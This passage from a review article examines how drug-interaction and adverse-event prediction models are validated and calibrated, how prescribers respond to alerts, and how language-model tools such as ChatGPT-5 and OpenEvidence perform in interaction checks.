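Frydenlund and colleagues also compare ADAPTiP with five earlier tools, whose AUROCs range from 0.59 for one developed on Irish inpatients to 0.89 for one from a hospital in Uganda. These AUROCs were measured on different patients with different definitions of harm, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Two of the five, including the Ugandan one, use a hospital stay of at least 10 or 12 days as an input. The length of stay isn't known at admission, and drug harm can itself prolong it. A fair comparison would run all the tools on the same patients, and the reporting guidelines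 the team followed recommend this.

### One hospital and 73 events

Kim and colleagues' study is more typical because it tested the model only on patients from the hospital where it was trained. They held out a random fifth of the patients for testing, so the training and test data shared the same doctors, laboratory and coding habits. They had ten years of records and could have trained on the early years and tested on the later ones.

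The test set contained about 1,500 patients but only about 73 events, so the confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.705 is wide, from 0.634 to 0.776. Results for a single disease would be much less certain. Of all 7,505 patients, 344 had chronic kidney disease. Even if one in eight of them had an adverse event, which is the rate among people on ten or more medicines, the test set would contain only about nine events in kidney patients, too few to tell whether the model works for them.

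Kim and colleagues acknowledge the lack of external validation and ask for multicentre studies before routine use. They also suggest that patients whom the model classifies as low risk could avoid unnecessary intensive monitoring. At the threshold they tested, the logistic regression model missed 30 of the 73 patients who had an event. Just under 3% of the roughly 1,050 patients it classified as low risk had an event, compared with 4.9% of all patients. That difference is small for a decision to reduce monitoring, and it could be even smaller in patients with another disease.

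### Leaving out one disease at a time

Developers who have records covering several diseases can test for this before release. The usual name for the method is leave-one-cohort-out testing:

1. List the disease cohorts before training, and record every diagnosis that each patient has.
2. Choose one disease and remove everyone who has it from the training data, including people who also have other diseases.
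3. Repeat the whole development on the remaining patients, including the choice of inputs, the handling of missing values and the threshold for a flag.
4. Run the finished model on the disease left out. Report the patients, the events, the AUROC, the sensitivity and precision at the threshold, and how well the stated probabilities match what happened.
5. Train a separate model within that disease and cross-validate it, to see how well its patients' risk can be predicted at all.
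6. Put the patients back and repeat with the next disease.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong because older patients rarely have only one condition. In Kim and colleagues' data, 56% had high blood pressure, so excluding every patient with that diagnosis from training would remove more than half of the records. If the developer kept the patients who also had another diagnosis, the model would be trained on patients with the disease it is meant to be tested on.

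Step 5 separates two explanations for a low score. Suppose a model trained on patients without heart failure scores 0.62 on patients who have it. If a model trained on heart failure patients scores 0.80, the first model didn't transfer. If the second model also scores 0.62, these inputs probably don't distinguish the patients well enough, and more training data from other diseases won't help.

Each cohort needs its own row in the report because an average can hide poor performance in one of them. For example, AUROCs of 0.78, 0.77, 0.76, 0.75 and 0.58 average 0.73, which seems acceptable even though the model performs poorly in the fifth cohort.

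Each row should also show the number of events, because they largely determine how precise the result is. This table gives the approximate uncertainty around an AUROC of 0.75:

| Patients | Events | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 400 | 0.72–0.78 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.69–0.81 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 0.63–0.87 |

The cohort of 500 patients gives a better answer than the cohort of 4,000 with 20 events. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 events in a validation set, but many datasets have fewer. In the scoping review of hospital models, the studies of kidney damage from drugs had an average of 96 affected patients before the data were split into training and test sets.

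The results then point to different remedies:

| Result in the cohort left out | Probable reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking holds but the probabilities are wrong | Background risk differs | Recalibrate with that cohort's data |
| Ranking falls, but a model trained within the cohort does well | Drug effects, other medicines or recording differ | Retrain with that cohort included and test on new patients |
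| Ranking is poor for both models | Inputs don't separate these patients | Find better inputs or exclude the cohort |
| Too few events to tell | Harm is rare or the cohort is small | Restrict use and collect more data |

ADAPTiP seems to fit the top row, since its ranking held up but its probabilities were too low. Recalibrating would be premature, though, because the complaints in the general-practice data may overlap with the outcome. The team would first need to define the complaints the same way in both settings and count only those recorded before the harm.

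Testing a model on held-out diseases within one hospital doesn't show whether it works where the laboratory, coding and prescribing habits differ. Developers therefore need to test separately on held-out hospitals, and ideally held-out countries, because results are easier to interpret when only one thing changes at a time. ADAPTiP's move changed the patients, the inputs and the definition of harm at once, so nobody can tell which change raised the AUROC.

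### Diseases that nobody can test

Most of the thousands of diseases have too few patients in any dataset to provide 100 events, so a developer can reasonably object that requiring a test in each would keep every model out of use. The interaction checkers that hospitals already rely on never passed such a test either.

A developer doesn't need to test a model on every one of the many diseases patients may have. It should choose cohorts that differ in factors that alter risk, such as kidney function, the background rate of harm and the usual co-prescribed drugs. A kidney clinic, a cancer ward and a rheumatology clinic would test a model under more varied conditions than three cardiology clinics would. Patients with different rare diseases can share a cohort if their treatments are similar, for example if they all take drugs that suppress the immune system.

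Results from several cohorts also give an estimated range for a model's performance in a new cohort, just as Cappello and colleagues' nine studies imply a range of 0.61 to 0.94. With five or six cohorts, that range will usually be wide, but it is still more useful than the average to a clinic whose patients differ from those already tested.

Existing checkers are only a limited comparison for these models. A pharmacist who sees an alert for digoxin and amiodarone can look up the mechanism and work out that kidney disease makes the interaction worse. A risk score of 12% gives the pharmacist much less to reason with, so the model depends more heavily on testing in similar patients.

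Switching a model off for every untested disease also has a drawback, since people with rare conditions often take unusual drug combinations and have the least other evidence to protect them. A sensible compromise is to let a high score in an untested cohort prompt a medication review, because a false alarm takes up some of a pharmacist's time, but not to show a low score as "low risk" or let it cancel a review that would otherwise take place.

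## Can the model's stated probabilities be believed?

A prescriber can read a risk score of 12% as a 12% probability only if the model is calibrated. A high AUROC doesn't show calibration, because it measures only ranking. A model can also be calibrated overall without ranking drug pairs at all, for example by giving every pair the average interaction rate.

The few published checks suggest that interaction models can be well calibrated for familiar drugs but are poorly calibrated for new ones.

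### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model scores 1,000 drug combinations and, for simplicity, uses only four different probabilities.

| Stated probability | Combinations | Interactions expected | Interactions found | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 10 | 30 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 30 | 54 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 36 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 60 | 0.60 |
| All | 1,000 | 180 | 180 | 0.18 |

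Calibration in the large compares the average stated probability with the overall observed frequency. Both are 18% here, so the model passes, even though its stated probability is wrong in every row.

The calibration slope shows whether the probabilities are too extreme. It is the slope of a line fitted to predict the outcomes from the model's log odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The slope here is about 0.5, so the model's log odds are spread about twice as widely as they should be, making its low probabilities too low and its high ones too high.

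Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of cases in each group. In the table it is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.088. When interactions are rare, ECE can be small even if the alerts are poorly calibrated. If a model scored 10,000 combinations and was perfectly calibrated except for 100 alerts at 0.90, of which 60 were right, its ECE would be 0.003.

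The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.133. Predicting 18% for every combination would score 0.148, and replacing each stated probability with its row's observed frequency would score 0.120. Miscalibration therefore accounts for about 0.013 of the model's score, and the rest depends on how well the model separates interactions from harmless combinations.

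*Calibration*, a 2019 summary of guidance for clinical models, recommends checking the calibration curve, intercept and slope whenever developers test a model on outside patients. It describes perfect calibration for every kind of patient as unattainable.

### The one-to-one training mix

The most common fault comes from training on equal numbers of recorded interactions and unrecorded pairs. Half of the training pairs then interact, so the model's probabilities are too high wherever interactions are rarer.

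Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds that a pair interacts are the odds before anyone looks at the two drugs, multiplied by the strength of the evidence about them. Training fixes the starting odds at 1 to 1. If there is one true interaction for every 20 harmless combinations in use, the starting odds should be 1 to 20, while the evidence stays the same:

corrected odds = stated odds × (real starting odds ÷ training starting odds)

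A stated probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1/20 gives odds of 0.45, or a probability of 0.45 ÷ 1.45 = 0.31.

| Stated probability | 1 true case per 2 non-cases | 1 per 20 | 1 per 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The correction assumes that the model was calibrated on its own balanced data. If it was already overconfident there, the corrected probabilities will be wrong too.

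The correction also assumes that only the proportion of interactions changes, and that interacting and harmless cases look the same as they did in training. The second assumption failed for ADAPTiP, the Irish model for older patients. Drug harm affected 45% of its hospital patients and 74% of its general-practice patients, so the correction would multiply every general-practice patient's odds by about 3.4. But the harmed patients in general practice also had more of the complaints that the model counts, which already raised their scores. Frydenlund and colleagues judged the uncorrected calibration adequate by eye in both settings, so the correction would probably have overshot.

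Finally, the correction requires the true proportion of interacting drug pairs, but databases give only the recorded one. If the true ratio were 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 20, the 0.90 would become 0.47.

The proportion of pairs that interact is especially uncertain for *KG-DFI* (Kang, Lee and Yoo, 2026), a model for interactions between drugs and foods. Kang, Lee and Yoo trained its yes/no version on 1,642 recorded interactions and 1,642 random unrecorded pairs. Their training database records only 957 of the 822,325 drug–food pairs in their wider screening set, or about 1 in 860. If that were the true proportion, a stated probability of 0.99 would fall to about 0.10. The true proportion is probably higher, because many food interactions go unrecorded, but nobody knows by how much.

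Kang and colleagues checked calibration on a second version, which predicts the type of interaction, and found it systematically overconfident, especially for the rare "negative" and "harmful" types. That version was trained without unrecorded pairs, but its training gave extra weight to rare types. This probably had a similar effect, since the model learned as if those types were more common than they are. The team also checked 20 top-ranked predictions, all with scores above 0.99, against published research. The research supported the predicted type for eight and a different type for seven. They found no evidence for the other five.

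### Recalibrating a finished model

Platt scaling corrects probabilities after training by fitting two numbers, *a* and *b*, to cases with known answers that the model did not train on:

new log odds = *a* + *b* × old log odds

For the model in the first table, *b* is about 0.5 and *a* is about −0.6. Platt scaling would change a predicted 0.90 to 0.62 and a predicted 0.02 to 0.07, close to the observed rates of 0.60 and 0.06.

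Temperature scaling adjusts only *b*. It can make extreme probabilities less extreme, but it can't fix a wrong starting rate because, in a yes/no model, it leaves 0.50 at 0.50. The odds correction keeps *b* at 1 and adjusts only *a*, setting it to −3.0 for a ratio of 1 to 20. Platt scaling can correct both problems if the cases used to fit it have the same proportion of interactions as real use. Fitting it on another balanced dataset would leave the starting rate wrong.

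Friesacher, Engkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, tested Platt scaling on a task closely related to drug interactions. Their small neural networks predicted whether a compound blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme MAO-A, or hERG, a protein whose blockage can disturb the heart's rhythm. They kept whole clusters of similar compounds out of training, so the test compounds were chemically unfamiliar. The tables in the preprint, *Achieving Well-Informed Decision-Making in Drug Discovery* (2024), show the effect:

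| Target | Network settings chosen by | ECE before | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP3A4 | AUROC | 0.180 | 0.042 | 0.768 |
| CYP3A4 | Loss | 0.070 | 0.037 | 0.798 |
| MAO-A | AUROC | 0.238 | 0.057 | 0.695 |
| MAO-A | Loss | 0.170 | 0.047 | 0.722 |
| hERG | AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.761 |
| hERG | Loss | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.806 |

AUROC doesn't change because Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order. Loss is the quantity that a network minimises in training, and it penalises confident mistakes. The "loss" rows show that choosing the network's settings by loss instead of AUROC more than halved the initial calibration error for CYP3A4 and hERG and gave a higher AUROC on the test compounds for all three targets. Friesacher and colleagues caution that these results may not hold for larger networks.

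### Calibration of drug-interaction models

Few developers of drug–drug interaction models publish calibration results. The most informative results come from Gil-Sorribes, Filella-Merce and Molina (2026), in *A Description-Derived Drug-Drug Interaction Benchmark Reveals Split-Dependent Molecular Representation Rankings*. They sorted 1.39 million drug pairs from DrugBank into six interaction types by the wording of their descriptions, then trained models to predict the type. The table shows the best model on each test.

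| Test | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair split | 0.905 | 0.991 | 0.019 |
| One new drug | 0.672 | 0.887 | 0.171 |
| Two new drugs | 0.496 | 0.758 | 0.318 |
| Two new drugs with unfamiliar core structures | 0.343 | 0.689 | 0.322 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is about 17 times as large with two new drugs as with known ones. ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but overconfidence is the likely explanation. If all of the error were overconfidence, the models' average confidence would have been about 0.92 with known drugs and 0.81 with two new ones, while their accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.50. A user who saw only the confidence scores would then miss most of the drop in accuracy.

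These models classify recorded interactions by type, so the results don't show whether a model can accurately estimate the probability that two drugs interact at all.

MARD, the language model that gave a confidence of 0.85 for voriconazole and axitinib, had an ECE of 0.228 on pairs of familiar drugs in its developers' tests. Predictions with a confidence between 0.80 and 0.90 were right 29 percentage points less often than stated, or a little over half the time. The answer for voriconazole and axitinib was correct, but its 0.85 greatly overstated how often such predictions are right.

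Overconfidence is also prevalent among related models that suggest medicines from health records, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Advancing Confidence Calibration and Quantification in Medication Recommendation*. They point out that confidence in each separate medicine does not give a confidence for the whole combination.

### Detecting unreliable predictions

Recalibration improves probabilities on average, but it doesn't identify the individual cases where a prediction is unreliable. One way to find them is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The spread of their predictions indicates how much a prediction depends on chance. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (2019), networks that differed only in their random seed gave widely different probabilities of death for the same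 intensive-care patient. The average hides this disagreement, so the software would need to report the spread as well.

Averaging an ensemble does not reliably fix calibration. When Friesacher and colleagues chose the settings by loss, combining 50 networks barely changed the calibration error for CYP3A4, from 0.070 to 0.067. Ensembles can also be overconfident about unfamiliar chemistry. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) tested one that predicts how compounds change gene activity. The true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction 60% of the time and within two 89% of the time, compared with the expected 68% and 95%. The spread was still informative, since predictions with a wider spread had larger errors.

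Networks trained on the same data can also share mistakes. If every network learned to treat unrecorded drug pairs as harmless, all 50 may give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

Another approach is to check whether the input resembles the training data. For a pair-level model, the check could measure each drug's structural similarity to its nearest training drug, or count the enzymes, targets and interactions on record for it. In KG-DFI, five of the seven predictions that disagreed with published research involved ferric maltol, an iron medicine with far fewer recorded links than two similar iron medicines. Kang and colleagues suggest marking predictions for drugs with few recorded links as less certain. For a patient-level model, the check could identify patients whose kidney function, age or medicines fall outside the range seen in training.

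Unfamiliar inputs don't always produce more errors. MARD was right for 78% of the pairs involving the drugs least common in training and 66% of those involving the most common. The conventional models it was compared with were right for fewer than half of the pairs in the rarest group. Developers therefore need to test whether their measure of unfamiliarity predicts mistakes before using it to withhold answers.

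### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. For a model that predicts whether two drugs interact, a 90% guarantee works like this:

1. Set aside cases with known answers that the model did not train on, for example 99 pairs.
2. Give each pair an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer.
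3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with *n* cases and a tolerated error rate α, the cut-off is the score at rank (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new pair, calculate the error score that each possible answer would have, and keep every answer at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off for the error score is 0.70. A drug pair with an interaction probability of 0.85 gets the single answer "interacts", because "harmless" would have an error score of 0.85, which is above the cut-off. A pair at 0.50 keeps both answers, so the result is inconclusive.

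The guarantee holds because, if the new pair comes from the same source as the other 99, any of the 100 could equally well have been the new one. The new pair's true error score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct answer stays in the set. The model doesn't need to be accurate or calibrated for this to work, though the set will often contain both answers if the model is poor.

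According to *Concepts and Applications of Conformal Prediction in Computational Drug Discovery* (2019), validity depends on exchangeability, the condition that any of the cases could have been the new one. A new drug can break this condition. If the 99 pairs all involve familiar drugs, the new drug's error scores will tend to be higher than theirs, and more than 10% will exceed the cut-off while the software still reports 90%. The same can happen when a hospital sets the cut-off using heart failure patients and then applies it to transplant patients.

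Developers can reduce the problem by setting the cut-off on drugs that were also absent from training. Rakhshaninejad, Jürgens and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Estimation in Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, did this for models that predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins. When both the drug and the protein were new, all the methods came reasonably close to the intended coverage. When only the drugs were new, every method fell short at both the 90% and 95% levels. The researchers suggest that using one fixed test set may be partly responsible. Another possible reason is that each drug appears in dozens of pairs, so a few unusual drugs can affect many results. Newly approved drugs are harder still, because they may belong to families unlike any of the drugs used to set the cut-off.

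Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers all cases together, so where interactions are rare, a method can meet it and still miss most of them. Krstajic (2020), in *A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings*, warned of pitfalls in the versions that drug researchers were then using for yes/no questions. A safer version sets a separate cut-off using only true interactions, so that the guarantee applies to them, but this takes more data. To guarantee that the set includes "interacts" for 99% of severe interactions, a developer needs at least 99 confirmed severe cases. With fewer, the rule can't exclude anything.

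### The price of abstaining

A model that declines to answer hard cases will look better on the rest. Having MARD answer each question eight times and combining the answers reduced its ECE from 0.228 to 0.151. Also letting it abstain reduced the ECE to 0.068, but it then answered only 38.7% of the pairs.

They also set a separate confidence threshold for each type of interaction, aiming for 85% accuracy among the answers given. The model answered 72% to 74% of the pairs, but only 61% to 64% of those answers were correct. They had set the thresholds using familiar drugs, but the model fell almost as far short on new pairs of familiar drugs as on new drugs, so unfamiliar drugs can't be the main reason it missed the target.

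A developer who reports accuracy after abstention should also report the share of cases answered and how many true interactions were among the unanswered ones. For example, if a model flags 45 of the 50 true interactions it answers but abstains on another 50, its sensitivity is 90% on the answered cases and 45% overall. The software also has to display each abstention, so that users aren't falsely reassured by the absence of an alert.

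## What do clinicians do when the model warns, and when it stays silent?

A calibrated probability helps a patient only if the prescriber reacts to it sensibly. Prescribers dismiss most interaction alerts, and when the software fails to flag a dangerous drug, they often miss it too.

### Prescribers override most interaction alerts

Prescribers override an alert when they dismiss it and order the drug anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which prescribers overrode 56% to 96% of interaction alerts. Showing only the worst combinations doesn't solve the problem. Between 2019 and 2021, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts graded "very severe", according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

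Doctors who override an alert often say they will follow its advice while keeping both drugs. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. Their most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27%), which together accounted for about 60% of overrides. It is less certain that they followed the advice, because giving a reason takes much less effort than ordering a blood test and reading the result.

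Reviewers who check patients' charts afterwards disagree about how many overrides were justified. In the studies that Poly and colleagues list, reviewers judged between 0% and 84% of interaction-alert overrides appropriate. (Their summary gives an upper end of 95%, which matches none of the listed results.) Differences in the reviewers' criteria probably explain much of this range. Two of the studies covered 2009 to 2011 and reported the same override rate, 60%, but reviewers judged 12% of the overrides appropriate in one and 68% in the other.

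The 68% comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, in which reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode alerts most often. The reviewers judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate. Of these, 45 raised the risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 of serotonin syndrome and 26 of damage to the heart.

Useless alerts may also make prescribers worse at handling useful ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a chart review of medication alerts of all kinds, found that only 7.3% of alerts were clinically appropriate and that physicians responded wrongly to 6% of all alerts. Nearly two-thirds of the wrong responses were to appropriate alerts, so physicians mishandled roughly 4 in every 100 alerts that way, which is more than half of the appropriate ones. The researchers suspect that physicians who keep overriding useless alerts start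 overriding useful ones out of habit.

### Reducing alerts without hiding dangerous pairs

A single rule can cause a large share of alerts. At the teaching hospital, 49.8% of the very severe alerts concerned one combination, a newer anticoagulant tablet with low-molecular-weight heparin, an injected anticoagulant. Taking both at once can cause serious bleeding, but doctors also routinely switch patients from one to the other. The researchers blame false alerts partly on a screening interval that was too broad, which can make the software treat a switch as an overlap. They also point out that the software ignored patient data such as the QTc, the heart-rate-corrected QT interval. Both faults can be fixed without machine learning.

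Removing unimportant alerts also seems to help. The practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened out many of these alerts, and their clinicians accepted 40% of the rest, compared with about 12% at the teaching hospital. The comparison is loose because the settings and years differ.

Developers have also trained models to filter alerts. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* does this for alerts about a medicine and a patient's disease, not about pairs of drugs. It is tempting to train such filters on prescribers' past responses, so that they hide alerts prescribers nearly always dismiss.

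In the primary-care data, clinicians overrode about 14,900 of 24,849 alerts. A filter that predicted their responses perfectly would score very well in a test, but it would hide all 14,900. Reviewers judged 32% of the overrides they sampled inappropriate. If that rate held for all the overrides, about 4,700 of the hidden alerts would be warnings that clinicians should have heeded. The real number is probably lower, because the reviewers sampled only the heaviest overriders.

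Hiding an alert can do harm even if the prescriber would have ignored it, because pharmacists use alerts too. Pharmacists at the teaching hospital reviewed overrides afterwards and recommended a change in 3.2% of them, and prescribers accepted 79% of the recommendations. That is about 25 accepted changes per 1,000 reviewed overrides, all of which would have been lost if a filter had deleted the alerts first. A filter is much safer if it hides alerts from prescribers but keeps them on the pharmacist's list.

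Anyone buying an alert filter should ask for a sample of the suppressed alerts, graded by pharmacists who don't know how the prescriber responded. A small sample is only weak evidence that the filter is safe. If the pharmacists find no harmful combination among 300 suppressed alerts, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 in every 10,000 (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size).

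### When the software misses the error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because no alert appeared, and commission errors, in which they act on a wrong alert.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured what prescribers do when software warns of a dangerous medicine and when it misses one. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list included one medicine that was clearly dangerous for that patient. Every student did three cases without alerts, three with correct alerts, and three in which the software missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. Students could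 use a standard drug reference throughout, and were told that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Compared with no alerts, correct alerts cut students' rate of omission errors by about five-sixths, while wrong alerts raised it by more than half. Students missed 28 drug interactions with no alerts, 7 with correct alerts and 60 with wrong ones. Interrupting the students or giving them longer medication lists made no clear difference.

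The experiment did not test what happens when the software gives no warning at all. Whenever the software missed the dangerous medicine, it also flagged a safe one in the same case, which may have distracted students or led them to think they had dealt with the problem. The students were also beginners treating imaginary patients, so the rates in real clinics will differ.

These students obeyed most false alerts, while hospital doctors override nearly all alerts, true or false. The findings are compatible because the students saw one alert per case from a system described to them as highly accurate, whereas the doctors see many from a system they have learned to distrust. If developers make alerts accurate enough to end the doctors' fatigue, the doctors' position becomes more like the students'. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which more reliable automation led to more automation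 bias.

The students' error rates allow a rough estimate of how good a checker must be. If it catches a share *s* of the dangerous combinations, then:

share missed by users = *s* × 8.3% + (1 − *s*) × 77.8%

The table applies this to the recall of DeepDDI in the ColdDDI benchmark.

| Checker | Recall | Share missed by users |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| DeepDDI, both drugs known | 0.96 | 11% |
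| DeepDDI, one new drug | 0.68 | 31% |
| DeepDDI, two new drugs | 0.51 | 42% |
| Break-even | 0.41 | 49% |

On these figures, even a mediocre checker is better than none. They overstate the model's benefit, though, because most prescribers already have a rule-based checker and would miss fewer than 49% of interactions without the model. Even if the model helps on average, a patient whose interaction it misses is worse off than with no software, because the prescriber then overlooks the interaction 78% of the time instead of 49%. If the model is weakest on new drugs, this harm falls on the patients taking them.

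Telling people to be careful has had little success. Lyell and colleagues list remedies that researchers have tried, including training about automation bias, exposure to the machine's failures and prompts to verify. In some experiments, people looked at all the information that contradicted the machine's advice and still followed it.

### Asking a chatbot

Clinicians can now ask a language model about drug interactions. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* that a rule-based checker finds every pair in its own database every time. A language model has no such list, so a user can't look up which pairs it covers.

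In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (2026), Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in Türkiye in September 2025. They asked it to report only major or contraindicated interactions and compared the answers with UpToDate's interaction checker. In the abstract, they report a sensitivity of 69.8% and a specificity of 52.4%.

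Those figures measure how well the model separates "major" from "contraindicated" interactions, not whether it can tell an interaction from a harmless pair. The researchers left out the 17 patients for whom UpToDate listed no serious interaction, then counted "major" as the positive class and "contraindicated" as the negative one. The 52.4% is the share of "contraindicated" patients on whom ChatGPT-5 agreed with UpToDate (11 of 21). ChatGPT-5 had given all 17 excluded patients at least one serious alert, so its specificity on the question a prescriber would ask, whether a patient has a serious interaction, was 0 out of 17.

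The breakdown of its 726 alerts is more informative:

| UpToDate's grade for the same pair | Alerts from ChatGPT-5 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 349 | 48% |
| No action needed | 35 | 5% |
| Monitor | 262 | 36% |
| Consider changing treatment (major) | 59 | 8% |
| Avoid (contraindicated) | 21 | 3% |

Only 11% of ChatGPT-5's alerts matched a combination that UpToDate grades as serious, and the model also missed 25 major interactions. These counts are rough. The paper reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which can't be right if 84 of the 101 patients had at least one. UpToDate is also only one of several references, and they disagree with each other, so some of the 349 unmatched alerts may be real interactions.

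AI tools that search medical literature before answering can overstate risk too. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compared Elsevier's ClinicalKey AI with the Lexidrug database on 280 known interactions. The two agreed on the mechanism in over 99% of cases, but ClinicalKey AI advised avoiding the combination 174 times, compared with 110 for Lexidrug, and changing the treatment 32 times, compared with 108 for Lexidrug. It also rated the evidence as "high" for 85% of the pairs, while Lexidrug did so for 23.5%. ClinicalKey AI often advised against combining certain cancer tablets with acid-reducing drugs, which can cut the tablets' absorption by 40–60%. Following that advice could leave a cancer patient with untreated stomach symptoms when there may be a way to manage both conditions. The test included no harmless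 pairs, so it didn't measure how often the tool would report an interaction that doesn't exist.

Older and smaller models often missed dangerous pairs. Blotske and colleagues hid one interacting pair in each of 250 lists of four to six drugs and asked three models to find it, which they did in 69% to 80% of cases. The models missed 20% to 30% of the pairs that patients should never take together, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Every list contained an interaction, so the models never had to decide that there was none. *RxSafeBench* (2025) places each interaction in a simulated consultation. GPT-4 got 30% of its 1,380 interaction cases right, the best result among the proprietary models. Newer models probably do better on both tests.

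The most encouraging result comes from *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), which covers medication problems in general. A clinician found problems that needed action in 206 of 277 patients, and the language-model system flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval 98.2% to 100%). It correctly cleared 59 of the other 71 patients, a specificity of 83%.

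The system had perfect sensitivity, but it got every issue right for only 121 of the 206 patients. For the other 85, it was right that something needed attention but only partly right about what. A prescriber who fixed only the problem on the screen could leave another one in place. The sensitivity score doesn't measure this risk of false reassurance because it counts only whether each patient received a flag.

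OpenEvidence, a search tool that answers clinical questions with citations, raises a similar difficulty. The company claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians use it. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, September 2026) describes a study in which Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked the tool medication questions. The tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug and answered a question about managing miscarriage with research that didn't apply. Neither error concerns a drug interaction, and individual examples don't give an error rate.

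The miscarriage answer matters here because a citation makes an answer look checked. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations in the tool's answers to 150 prompts and found no confirmed fabrications. They didn't assess whether the references supported the answers. To check that, a clinician still has to read the cited paper, a step that people under automation bias tend to skip.

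OpenEvidence may still be better than the alternatives clinicians use. In a test of 30 drug-information questions described in Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026), it scored 17.8 out of 25 and ChatGPT scored 15.7, but pharmacists scored higher than every chatbot.

### Do fewer patients come to harm?

Most studies of alerts measure what prescribers do, which is a poor substitute for counting injuries. They treat an accepted false alert as a success, even though the prescriber may have withheld a drug the patient needs, and an overridden true alert as a failure, even though the prescriber may have prevented an injury by checking the patient's potassium twice a week.

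One practical reason researchers count clicks is sample size. The table uses invented rates to show roughly how many cases per group a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| What the trial counts | Without the tool | With the tool | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts accepted | 10% | 20% | 200 alerts |
| Patients injured, if the tool halves the risk | 2% | 1% | 2,300 patients |
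| Patients injured, if the tool cuts the risk by a tenth | 2% | 1.8% | 73,000 patients |

The last row is the realistic one if prescribers change treatment after only one alert in ten. In that case, even a model that found every interaction could prevent little more than a tenth of the injuries, unless the alerts also led to closer monitoring.

The evidence on injuries is also thin, even for ordinary interaction checkers. The systematic review *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which searched for randomised trials and prospective cohort studies from 1990 to the end of 2024, describes the effect of this software on patient outcomes as unproven. A vendor who promises that a learned model will reduce injuries is claiming a benefit not yet demonstrated for ordinary checkers.

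Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides, and all five reported an increase. This suggests heeding good alerts protects patients, but three of the five studies took place in intensive care, where the sickest patients probably have both more overrides and more complications. One of the five covered only dose alerts and another only allergy alerts.

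Research on machine learning has concentrated on accuracy. *Key use cases for artificial intelligence* (Syrowatka, Song and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 78 studies published up to September 2020 that aimed to predict or detect adverse drug events. Seventy-three assessed only technical performance, and none was a randomised trial. The newer review described earlier, which covered 115 studies, found only two models in live clinical use.

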